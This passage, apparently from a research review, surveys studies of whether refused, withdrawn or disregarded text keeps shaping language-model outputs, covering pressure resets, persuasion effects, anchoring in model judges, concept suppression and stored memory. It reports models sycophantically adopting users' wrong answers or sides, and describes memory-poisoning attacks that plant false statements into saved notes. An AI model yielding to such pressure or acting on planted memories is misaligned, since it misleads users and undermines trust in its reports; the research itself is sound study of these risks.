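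The shuffled conversations are evidence against that description. Shuffling hardly changed the angles (for Llama on the first refusal dataset, they went from 67 to 69 degrees), but the traces dropped almost to 1. So a wide angle can occur with very little persistence. The angle seems to measure how differently the network represents refusing and answering, rather than how strongly the conversation influences later replies. The paper says that its correlation doesn't establish a cause.

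### A false claim that the user takes back

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compares matched runs, although the text in question is a false claim rather than a refused request. Seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters answered 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which covers harder academic subjects. For each question, a simulated user argued for the same wrong answer three times, first saying it might be correct, then that they were fairly sure of it, and finally that it was definitely correct. The model answered after each of these messages.

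The user then asked the model to reset the conversation, ignore the earlier preference completely and answer from factual knowledge only. All the earlier messages stayed in the context. Shnaidman calls what remains *hysteresis*, a term from physics for a system that doesn't return to its starting point once a force is removed. For the wrong answer *w*,

$$\Delta = P(w\mid \text{pressure, then reset})-P(w\mid \text{question alone})$$

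On average, the models gave the wrong answer a probability of 10.1% when they saw only the question (the control) and 40.4% after the pressure and the reset. The influence, as defined at the start, is therefore 30.3 points. A neutral conversation of the same length changed the probability by less than one point, so length isn't the cause.

Results differed greatly between the benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. On MMLU-Pro, every model kept a residue of 18 to 73 points. On TruthfulQA, four of the seven ended within six points of where they started, and Llama 3.1 8B ended slightly below its baseline. Perhaps a model returns more easily to an answer it has learned well, but the experiment doesn't test this.

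A model might just be repeating the letter it gave earlier, so Shnaidman shuffled the options and asked again. This test used only the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before the shuffle, the model chose the advocated wrong answer 73.0% of the time on TruthfulQA and 81.0% on MMLU-Pro. After the shuffle, it chose that answer, under its new letter, 54.8% and 59.8% of the time. It chose the old letter 22.8% and 11.8% of the time, close to the 22.4% and 11.1% expected from picking letters at random.

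That comparison slightly overstates the case that letters don't matter. The model chose the advocated answer more than half the time, which left fewer choices for the other letters. If it had spread the rest evenly, it would have chosen the old letter very roughly 13% and 5% of the time. The old letter probably had some influence too, but the content of the claim clearly had more.

The runs most relevant to refused text are those in which the model initially rejected the false claim, but Shnaidman doesn't report them separately. The models probably accepted the claim in most runs, since the average probability of the wrong answer after the strongest push was above 80% in 12 of the 14 pairings of model and benchmark. The context at the reset therefore contains both the user's claim and the model's own wrong answers, and Shnaidman acknowledges that the paper can't separate their effects. Some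 of the 30 points may come from the model staying consistent with its own earlier answers.

A model can recover well after a reset even if the earlier push greatly changed its answers. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answer rose to 93%, then returned to within about one point of its baseline. Gemma-2-9B, which came closest to resisting, recovered about as well. Its wrong answer reached only 24% under the strongest push and fell to 9.6% after the reset, compared with 8.7% at the start.

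### One message or steady pressure?

In a conversation log, the lasting influence of a single message is easy to confuse with the effect of repeating it. If a model refuses a request at turn one and complies at turn five, the first request may have influenced it the whole time, or the four later requests may have gradually weakened its refusal.

Shnaidman has some evidence that a single message can influence a model even after a reset. In five pairings with a large residue, he removed the pushes one group at a time and kept the final reset. The influence was 46 points with all three pushes in the context, 28 points with only the first, tentative suggestion, and zero with none. So one tentative suggestion and the model's reply to it had over half the effect of the full sequence in these models, which he selected because they recovered badly.

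A milder set of controls covered all 14 pairings. An earlier message mentioned the wrong answer once, and a scripted assistant reply promised to answer from factual knowledge. The residue was 16.5 points when the message only noted that some people mention the answer, 7.2 when it called the answer unsupported or incorrect, and 4.6 when it quoted the answer as an earlier user's claim that shouldn't count as evidence. The last two conditions are the study's closest match to text that a model reads and rejects. Labelling the claim as false removed most of the influence, but not all of it, compared with the 30.3 points left by sustained pressure. Because the rejection was scripted, a model's own rejection might work better or worse.

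In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose a patient and then face the same objection for ten turns, such as a physician saying "I believe you are wrong". The objection contains no medical information and repeating it adds nothing new, so any later change in diagnosis must come from the repetition, from the model's own replies in between, or from chance. The study lists repeated pressure among the factors that affect the models' decisions.

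It also shows that a single message can change a model's answer if it contains an argument. When a clinician supported a wrong answer with a plausible but invented view of the case, the models abandoned about 30% of their initially correct decisions. A conversation in which a user offers a new argument at every turn therefore tests several new influences, and the last argument may affect the model more than any lingering effect of the first.

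In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press an assistant on a contested subject, such as the death penalty, for five turns, adapting to each reply. A judge model classified each of the assistant's replies as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or refusing. In a sample of 289 conversations, 31.5% kept the same verdict from turn one to turn five. Another 26.6% began with a neutral reply or a refusal and ended in agreement, while 22.5% began that way and ended in disagreement.

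In 44.0% of conversations where the user had taken a side, the model didn't take the user's side at first but did by the end. When the user asked directly for the model's opinion, the share of replies matching the user's side rose from 22% at the first turn to 71% at the fifth. Some of the instability is noise, since two runs with identical settings ended in the same verdict only 79.1% of the time, and the judge changed 8% of its verdicts when the researchers reworded its instructions. But noise alone probably wouldn't push conversations so consistently towards the user.

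Here an initial refusal to take sides often disappears within five turns, which looks like the reverse of what Simhi and colleagues found. The two results are compatible, because in their experiment each turn brings a new request, while here the user keeps returning to the old one. How long a refusal lasts depends heavily on whether anyone is trying to overturn it, and neither experiment measures how long the refused text itself keeps influencing the model.

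To measure that, a researcher would present the text once, add *k* turns that have nothing to do with it, and then record the outcome:

$$I(k)=P(Y\mid \text{refused text},\,k\text{ neutral turns})-P(Y\mid \text{neutral text},\,k\text{ neutral turns})$$

Plotting *I* against *k* would show the decay directly. The neutral turns have to be identical in both groups, which rules out a simulated user who adapts to the replies. None of the experiments above produces this curve for a refused request.

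### From an argument to later work

Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) ask whether a conversation can change how an agent later does an unrelated task, which they call *persuasion propagation*. Their agent, which ran on the small model GPT-4.1 nano, first gave its view on a subject such as university tenure or the colonization of Mars. It then read one sentence arguing for the opposite view and answered prompts asking it to commit to that view and restate it. Finally, it did a web research or programming task. Control runs had either a neutral conversation with the same structure or no earlier conversation.

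The web research results, averaged over runs, were as follows.

| Earlier conversation | Runs | Time (seconds) | Searches | Pages visited | Domains visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 83.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Neutral | 150 | 61.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Persuasive, with a lasting change of view | 491 | 94.8 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Persuasive, without a lasting change of view | 259 | 97.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

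The headline result is that web research took 56% longer after persuasion than after a neutral conversation. Compared with no conversation at all, it took about 15% longer, and the number of domains didn't rise. In programming, the agent took 25 seconds after persuasion, 51 after a neutral conversation and 21 with no conversation. The neutral conversation therefore sped up web research and slowed down programming. As in Jordan's experiment, the control that was supposed to be inert had a sizeable effect.

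The last two rows matter more for refused text. Agents that didn't end up accepting the argument did research that looks almost exactly like that of the agents whose view changed. If accepting the argument caused the change, their research should instead resemble that of agents that had a neutral conversation. Jeong and colleagues also found that the combinations of persona and persuasive tactic that most often changed the agent's view didn't reliably produce larger changes in its work.

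Arguments based on evidence were an exception, with persuaded agents averaging 5.3 searches and the others 3.3. But nobody assigned agents to be persuaded, so the runs may have differed in other ways. The results suggest that an argument can change an agent's later work without persuading it, at least in this small model. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the conversation is responsible, and it may simply be that the agent's stated view was contradicted.

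### Ways to end the influence

A change of topic is the mildest reset, since it leaves all the earlier text in place. The drop in refusal traces after shuffling isn't good evidence that it works, because similar questions are an obvious alternative explanation. Jeong and colleagues tested it more directly in a separate experiment on opinions. They asked GPT-4.1 nano for its view, tried to change it, and then inserted eight unrelated questions and answers before asking again. Depending on the tactic, the model switched and stayed switched in 63% to 69% of trials, and switched and then reverted in 21% to 24%, so the unrelated exchanges usually didn't undo a change. However, the model also switched and stayed switched in 52% of trials with no persuasive tactic, which is the baseline for these figures.

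A user can also ask the model to forget, and software can edit the model's input. Shnaidman compared eight such operations and counted the model-benchmark pairs that returned to their baseline.

| Step before the final question | What remains of the pressure | Pairings restored, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a reset | Everything | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | Everything | 2 |
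| A system message says to ignore unsupported claims | Everything | 2 |
| The prompt tells the model to verify its answer first | Everything | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | A note that the user's claims aren't verified | 11 |
| A fresh statement of the task replaces it | A note that excludes earlier claims | 12 |
| Software removes all turns before the reset request | Nothing | 14 |
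| Software starts again with the original question | Nothing | 14 |

Instructions and edits do differ, but the counts exaggerate the difference. A pairing passes only if the probability of the wrong answer is within 2.5 points of the baseline and four other measures are also close. A reset that removes most of the influence can therefore still fail, as can one that makes the wrong answer less likely than it was at baseline. Starting again with the original question reproduces the baseline prompt exactly, so its score of 14 out of 14 is guaranteed.

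Adding good information can also outweigh the remaining influence without removing anything. When the final message included trusted evidence for the correct answer, the models chose the advocated wrong answer 4.3% of the time, compared with 41.2% after an ordinary reset. However, that evidence came from the benchmark's answers, so the prompt nearly supplied the solution.

These results apply only partly to refused requests, because a request for help with a crime remains evidence about the user whatever they say next, whereas a false claim about toads has no value once the user withdraws it. If a verbal reset always worked, anyone could make the model disregard that evidence by asking. Developers who want the model to stay wary after a sinister request, as Anthropic's constitution allows, should therefore want this reset to fail.

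Influence can also come from the model's own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* examined 96 turns in which a judge model had found that GPT-5.2 was carrying over a mistake or a misreading from an earlier reply. The researchers replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated passages of the same length, left the user's messages unchanged, and generated the turns again. The judge found no carryover in any of the new turns. This is good evidence that the content of the replies matters and not just their length, although some of the 96 turns might have shown no carryover if they had simply been rerun with the original replies. The filler also had side effects. In one case, the model apologized for the passages as if it had written them, describing them as garbage.

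Applied to a refusal, this edit would stop the request from influencing later behavior through the model's own reply, but not directly. Deleting only the request would do the opposite. To prevent both kinds of influence, software has to remove the whole exchange and any later turn that refers to it. Replacing the exchange with a summary can also leave the influence in place. Shnaidman's neutral summary worked in most cases, but it left out which answer the user had pressed for. A summary saying that the user asked for malware and the assistant declined would keep the main facts, so it would quite possibly keep the influence too.

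Starting a new session removes the whole earlier conversation at once, so that conversation can't influence the new session unless another part of the system brings the old material back.

### What stored memory can bring back

Some assistants carry information about refused text into later conversations, through saved memories or safety summaries like OpenAI's. The later model usually receives a note about the text instead of the text itself, so the kind of influence that remains depends on how the note is worded. Suppose a novelist asks how a character would build a bomb, and the assistant refuses. A note that the user writes thrillers might make later help more relevant, while a note that the user asked for bomb-making instructions might make the assistant more cautious with that user for months. Either note could omit the refusal, so the later model may have no information about how the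 earlier one judged the request.

Attackers can exploit the same route by placing text where an assistant will read it and trying to get a false statement saved as a fact about the user. The saved statement then returns in conversations the attacker never sees. The assistant's reply doesn't reliably show whether the attack worked. *Hidden in Memory* needed a separate label for assistants that agreed to a planted request in their reply but saved nothing. An assistant could also refuse in its reply and still save the statement, if one component writes the reply and another writes the notes. An evaluation therefore has to inspect the stored notes as well as the reply.

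A test of whether a reset removes the influence also has to include sessions that load saved notes. If an assistant saves a note in 5% of conversations, and the note shifts some later decision by 20 points, the average shift across all users is one point, which a comparison of new sessions would probably miss. For users who have the note, the full 20-point shift can return in every session that loads it, until someone deletes the note as well as the chat.

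## Can a model set aside text it has been told to disregard?

Researchers test whether a model can set aside text by putting an irrelevant word, number or claim in the context, sometimes with an instruction to ignore it, and checking whether it affects the output. These experiments provide only indirect evidence about refusals, because the models in them do not refuse anything. A refusal is the model's own response to the text, and producing one might make the text easier or harder to set aside.

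### Words that have nothing to do with the question

GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this *semantic leakage*, where an association with one part of the prompt appears in an answer to which that part is irrelevant. They wrote 109 prompts containing an irrelevant detail, paired each with a control prompt without it, and measured which of the two answers was closer in meaning to the detail. If the detail had no influence, the answer to the prompt containing it would be closer about half the time. Across 13 models and three measures of similarity, it was closer 61% to 86% of the time, though these figures don't show how much closer. Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than the same models without that training.

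Earlier text can still influence a model's output after the subject changes. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether models are just drawing overeager inferences from a person's tastes, which do reveal a little about that person, by attaching the detail to someone else. For example, a model reads that Henry likes koalas and then completes a sentence about Michael's favorite food. The first person's detail still influenced the completions of all nine models, and for four of them the effect was larger than when both sentences concerned the same person. In a second experiment, the models guessed the gender of an unnamed person. When that person had merely encountered something stereotypically female, such as by walking past a cosmetics store, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over male and female stereotypes, a passing encounter had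 73% of the effect of direct involvement, such as shopping in the store.

The influence doesn't even require a meaningful association. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a model gives a higher score to any token that has already appeared in the context, including a word picked at random. They call this *contextual entrainment*. For a token *t*, they measured

$$\Delta_t=\text{logit}(t\mid\text{context and question})-\text{logit}(t\mid\text{question alone})$$

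where the logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. A random word often became 10 to 100 times more probable, but it started from a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, so it would rarely become the answer.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. A context stating that bananas are green inside boosted "green" as an answer to a question about mangoes more than one stating that they are white inside boosted "white". The effect depends on a small part of the network. For questions about capital cities, Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the 1,024 attention heads (the components that carry information between positions in the text) in Llama 3.1 8B. The distracting city's average rank among possible next tokens then fell from 38th to 1,290th, close to its rank without any context.

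Larger models may be better at ignoring false claims and worse at ignoring stray words. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, repeated the measurement on seven models of the same family with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The boost from a false statement fell from 9.69 to 2.30 as the models grew, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. A second family showed the same pattern. Refused text contains both claims and words, so the two trends would work against each other. The largest of these models is small by current standards, and none had the refusal training that a modern assistant gets, so it is unclear whether the trends continue.

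Tone can carry over too. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (Köprü, Mashal and colleagues, 2025) found that an irrelevant emotional sentence shifted the mood of what small models wrote next, and that negative sentences had a stronger effect than positive ones. This might matter for refused requests, which are often unpleasant. The paper contradicts itself on whether prompting can reduce the effect.

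### A prior score that should not count

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) told models to ignore information, which those experiments did not do, in part of *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, a large study of models that grade text. They used a fixed set of 20 texts of decent quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models scored every text from 0 to 5. In the control runs, the model received the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the other runs, it also received a short block describing the text as a revision, with an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was random and always below 4, the threshold for accepting a text.

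The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and randomness setting, and obtained 185,271 valid ratings. They also ran a condition that mentioned only the revision. The table compares the full block with the control.

| Model | Change in score (95% interval) | Change in share of texts accepted (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
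| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores, although the interval for two of them barely excludes zero. The effect was much weaker for code review (average −0.05) than for the other kinds of text (−0.28 to −0.34).

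These shifts aren't necessarily mistakes, because the models couldn't know that the prior score was random, and a genuine low score from an earlier reviewer would be some evidence of a flaw. The block also added an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) shows more clearly that a number can have an effect by itself. Its factual questions opened with a sentence about a number on a slot machine, which was not evidence about the answer. The control runs replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. Low numbers lowered the answers and high numbers raised them in all four models, by up to a fifth of the range of options.

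Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4.1 with a single summary. One required the model to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring. The other was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision information. The warning ended with "Metadata MUST NOT influence your judgment."

| Added instruction | Score without the block | Score with the block | Difference |
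|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning to disregard | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

Neither remedy reduced the total effect, and step-by-step analysis increased it. The warning also raised scores by about a quarter of a point in runs that contained nothing to disregard. The score after the warning (4.043) should therefore be compared with a control that contains the warning but not the block. Comparing it with the original control (4.245) would wrongly suggest that the warning halved the effect.

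Without the warning, GPT-4.1 gave higher ratings when the prior score was higher. With the warning, its ratings no longer depended on the prior score's value, but they were still lower whenever the block was present. The model seems to have stopped using the number without returning to how it graded when there was no number. This finding is tentative because it comes from one model and one text.

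The same warning worked better on real data. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 human-labeled marketing messages into three compliance categories. Adding a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. The label may still have influenced individual messages. Even with the warning, seven messages that the model had classified correctly changed to the wrong label when it was added. Since accuracy was unchanged, at least seven others must have changed from wrong to right, though some of these changes may be noise.

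Of another 222 messages, which an older classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it wasn't shown the old label and 11.3% when it was. With the warning, the label still reduced the share corrected, from 29.7% to 22.5%.

Models don't follow every irrelevant cue. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models acting as judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. In *Judge AI* (2026), language models deciding a legal case disregarded how sympathetic a party was, a legally irrelevant factor that influences human judges. A model can recognize both kinds of cue as wrong or out of place from what it already knows, which may be why they are easier to ignore than a plausible score.

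### Ignoring and never having read

A model told to disregard text is supposed to answer as it would have without the text. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B made 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, in versions that varied the person's race and gender. A blinded version left both out. For each decision, they calculated the log-odds of "yes" and measured the distance from the log-odds in the blinded version. A distance of 1 means the odds differ by a factor of about 2.7.

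When the prompt included race and gender, the average distance from the blinded decisions was 3.85 for GPT-4.1 and 1.34 for Qwen. Telling the models to ignore this information increased the distance to 4.64 and 2.49, and asking them to answer as if they didn't know it increased it to 9.24 and 5.46. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, so a fairness audit that looked only at group averages could show an improvement even though individual decisions had moved further from the blinded ones.

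Some of this distance probably comes from the instructions. The blinded scenarios apparently didn't include them, and a sentence about discrimination may make a model more likely to say yes to anyone. As with the warning to judges, adding the same instructions to the blinded scenarios would separate their effect from that of the text the model was told to disregard.

Christian and Mazor also tried redaction within the conversation. After the full scenario, they inserted a version without race or gender as the model's own reply, and the user then asked the model to consider only that version. Differences between groups were no longer detectable, but the answers still differed from the blinded ones by 7.25 and 3.81. Letting the model send the redacted scenario to a fresh copy of itself did work, although Qwen often left gendered pronouns in.

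Trying to keep something out of the answer can also reverse its influence. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked for a short story that didn't mention or hint at it. No story contained the word. A second model then read two stories and tried to pick the one written with a given secret. It was right 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for Llama 4, where chance is 50%. Asking for secrecy didn't change the rate for Opus 4.6, but lowered it by 20 to 27 points for Llama 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Sonnet 4.6.

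The researchers then told the models to avoid themes and images associated with the word. For Opus 4.6, the guesser's success rate fell to 25%, far below chance, which means the secret word still influenced the stories, but in the opposite direction. Six of the seven models showed this reversal. When its secret word was "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds away in his car.

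Short jokes showed no leakage, mostly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret word was. A stock joke leaves almost no choices for the word to influence, so the lack of leakage is weak evidence that the models had set the word aside. It also doesn't rule out that the word was still present in the activations. Concealing a word isn't quite the same as disregarding it, because a model has to take the word into account to avoid it. The same is true when a model tries to avoid a topic it has just refused.

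### Wording that a model should treat as cosmetic

In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested how an instruction to disregard text affects models that are using tools. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each tool call, the model also rated its own distress from 1 to 7. The experiment doesn't depend on whether these ratings reflect real distress.

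One of the tools did nothing useful but was described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state. After a model used it, the distress rating on the next call was 1.17 points lower on average, although the task was still impossible. A plainly described tool that only reported the system's status lowered the rating less in all four models. Most of the effect came from the description rather than from the message the tool returned.

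Szeider then added an instruction that language about strain or baselines was cosmetic and that ratings should reflect only progress on the task. For Grok 4, the drop after using the tool was 1.12 points, compared with 1.38 without the instruction. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 2.41 points, compared with 1.52, though one unusual run inflates the larger figure and a plain average gives 1.71. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only ten runs per model, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

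Models chose when to use the tool, which complicates the comparison. If they tend to use it when their ratings are high, the next rating will probably be lower anyway. For Grok 4, the plain tool was followed by a drop of 0.57, so about half of the drop that remained under the instruction may have had nothing to do with the wording. Runs that combined the instruction with the plain tool would settle this, but the study has none.

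Opus 4.5 never used the tool in the ten runs with the instruction, compared with 32 uses without the instruction. GPT-5.1 used the tool too rarely to show a measurable change. There is no before-and-after result for Opus, but its average ratings over the whole session can be compared. They were 3.01 with the tool and no instruction, 3.53 with the instruction, and 3.65 with only the plain tool. By this measure, the instruction removed most of the influence on the ratings, but it did so by changing which tools Opus used. For an agent with real work to do, avoiding a useful tool because of its wording could be a bigger problem than the influence on its ratings.

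### Does rejecting text work better than ignoring it?

A refusal could plausibly reduce a text's influence more than an instruction to ignore it would, because the model judges that specific text in its own words and developers train models to refuse. In Shnaidman's controls, a user's claim had less than half as much influence when it was called unsupported or incorrect as when it was simply mentioned. But a refusal that names what it refuses also repeats that content in the context.

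The architecture of a standard language model gives a reason to expect that it can't completely reject text it has read. The model computes its internal representation of each token using only the text up to that point, and later text can't change that representation. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, showed the consequences with sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where a reader first thinks the man hunted the deer. The word "ran" rules out this misreading, but the misreading still affected the grammar that models preferred in the next sentence. In the two largest models examined this way, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, almost all of this effect disappeared when Ding replaced the representation of "the deer" with one from a version of the sentence with a comma that prevented the misreading.

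Ding also tested explicit corrections. A model read that a meeting was on Thursday, then a correction that it was on Monday, and had to confirm the day. In the control runs, Thursday was the day of a dinner, so the model read the word equally often. The withdrawn day still influenced eight of the nine models, with its odds against the correct day roughly 2 to 10 times higher than in the control runs. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, those odds were lower than in the control runs.

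In six of the nine models, the old value reached the answer through the text that came after it, including the correction, even though the correction never mentions Thursday. If refusals work similarly, a refusal could pass on the content of a request without naming it. But correcting a detail about a meeting doesn't involve declining anything, and the models differed in how the old value reached the answer.

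Repetition doesn't always strengthen an influence. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) asked seven models to restate every number in a prompt before making an estimate. The influence of an irrelevant number fell slightly on all five test questions, from an average of about 0.16 to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With so few questions, the result is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). More reasoning before answering didn't reduce the influence.

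A model that strongly rejects text can also discard too much. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the priority. The models correctly changed their answer 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept it only 46.7% of the time when the original candidate did. Many of the models seem to have rejected the candidate along with the withdrawn priority. A model that refuses a planted instruction could similarly discard accurate information that came with it.

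An experiment could separate the effect of rejecting text from the effect of repeating it. Suppose a user asks the model to forge a train ticket to Lyon or, in half the runs, to Porto. Later the user asks for a city in which to set a short story. The forgery request is no evidence about where a story should take place, so any effect of its destination is unwanted. Four batches of runs would differ in what follows the request:

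| | The city is not named again | The city is named again |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Its own refusal, with the city edited out | The same refusal, with the city in it |
| The user withdraws the request before the model answers | The user says to ignore the request | The user says to ignore the request about that city |

For each batch *b*, the outcome is

$$I_b=P(\text{Lyon}\mid\text{request names Lyon},b)-P(\text{Lyon}\mid\text{request names Porto},b)$$

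Because every run contains a forgery request, any general change in caution cancels out, and *I* measures only the influence of the city. A negative value would mean the model avoids the city, as Opus 4.6 avoided its secret words. If refusing marks text as rejected more effectively than an instruction does, *I* should be closer to zero in the top row than in the bottom row. If repetition reinforces the content, *I* should be larger in the right column than in the left. Both effects could also be real and cancel out in ordinary refusals, because these reject a request and name it in the same sentence.

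## What remains inside the network after a refusal or a suppressed thought?

A refusal doesn't change the activations at the request's tokens, because later text can't affect earlier activations. It takes experiments to find out whether the activations at later tokens also contain information about the request, and whether any of that information changes the output.

Most of the experiments are about concepts that a researcher told a model to avoid, so they involve disregarded text. Fewer examine refusals and planted instructions.

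### A concept the model must not mention

Psychologists reported in 1987 that telling people not to think of a white bear can make the thought more prominent. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears, and 136 short writing prompts, each in five versions. For the prompt "Describe an arctic environment," one version added nothing, and the others told the model to include a white bear, not to mention a white bear, not to mention or allude to a large white Arctic mammal, or not to mention flowers.

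For each concept and each layer, they trained a probe on sentences about the concept and similar sentences without it. The probe turns the activations *h* into a score between 0 and 1:

$$f(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b* so that sentences about the concept score high and the others score low. On new sentences, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.92, depending on the tokens used as input. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random sentence about the concept higher than a random sentence that isn't, so 0.5 is chance.

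Ramnauth and Scassellati then applied the probes to the five versions of each prompt, leaving out runs in which the model named a forbidden concept. The table gives average scores at the layer where forbidding the concept raised the score most.

| Tokens that the probe reads | Layer | Concept absent | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final token only | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.366 |
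| Average of all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| The concept's own tokens | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |

In deeper layers, requesting the concept usually gave a higher score than forbidding it, and at the final token the effect of forbidding it faded. Averaged over all layers, the scores in Llama were 0.772 when the prompt requested the concept, 0.553 when it forbade a description of the concept, and 0.138 when it left the concept out. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B gave the same order:

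$$f(\text{mentioned})>f(\text{suppressed})\gg f(\text{absent})$$

This is weaker than the human effect. In a true rebound, the concept would score higher when suppressed than when mentioned, and Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that their results don't consistently show that. The final-token scores do look like a rebound, but the wording of the prompts could also explain them. In the example prompts, the prohibition ends with "white bear", while the request to include one ends with "in the description". If early layers mainly combine neighboring words, the final token would score higher after the prohibition just because "white bear" is next to it.

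A similar objection applies to the whole experiment, because the probe may only be detecting the words of the instruction. At layer 0, apparently the network's input, a word has the same activations whatever surrounds it. The concept's own tokens scored 0.802 there, whether the prompt requested or forbade the concept, compared with 0.219 for prompts without it. Over 70% of the largest gap in the table therefore existed before the network had combined "do not" with "white bear".

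The version that forbids a description is meant to answer this objection, and partly does. It never names the concept, yet it raised the score in Llama's last layer from 0.138 to 0.668, so the probe isn't just matching the name. But the description shares words such as "white" with the sentences used to train the probe, and in Mistral the largest gap was again at layer 0, where only individual words can matter. The larger problem is that a model can't interpret a description of a polar bear without representing something like one. Since the average over all tokens includes the instruction's, a high score may mean only that the model has processed the instruction.

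### Reading the activations during the reply

A better test is to measure the model's activations while it writes about something else. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Claude models, asked a model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The researchers then compared the activations at the tokens of the copied sentence with a vector representing the word. Because the sentence is unrelated to the word, any match must have come from the instruction through the network.

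In Claude Opus 4.1, the match was strong when the model was told to think about aquariums, and much weaker but slightly above zero when it was told not to. Even the strong match disappeared by the final layer, so the word had effectively no influence on the copied text.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) identifies internal patterns that each make Claude more likely to produce a particular word later. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the corresponding pattern was less active than when they told it to think about it, but much more active than when they never mentioned it. Ramnauth and Scassellati found the same order with a different method.

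Anthropic also tested whether patterns of this kind affect the output. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and a pattern for "spider" is active although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The same internal pattern can therefore control one outcome and have no effect on another. These swaps involved information relevant to the task, so they don't show that a forbidden word can control the output in this way.

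### Does the suppressed concept reach the output?

Ramnauth and Scassellati first looked for such an effect in the model's attention to the concept's tokens, meaning how heavily it drew on them when processing other tokens. They had expected forbidding a concept to increase this attention, but the average share fell slightly, from about 1.2% when the prompt requested the concept to 1.0% when it forbade it. Attention rose in some individual heads, by as much as 6.8 percentage points in one head in layer 14. That head also gave the concept more attention when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt forbade something unrelated, although this comparison used only seven pairs of prompts. Attention measurements show which tokens a head draws on, but not whether this changes the reply.

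They then compared the meaning of each output with the concept, using a numerical measure of similarity.

| Added to the prompt | Outputs that name the concept (%) | Similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 0.275 |
| Request for the concept | 48.3 | 0.395 |
| Prohibition of the concept | 0.0 | 0.284 |
| Prohibition of a description of it | 0.0 | 0.282 |
| Prohibition of something unrelated | 12.3 | 0.299 |

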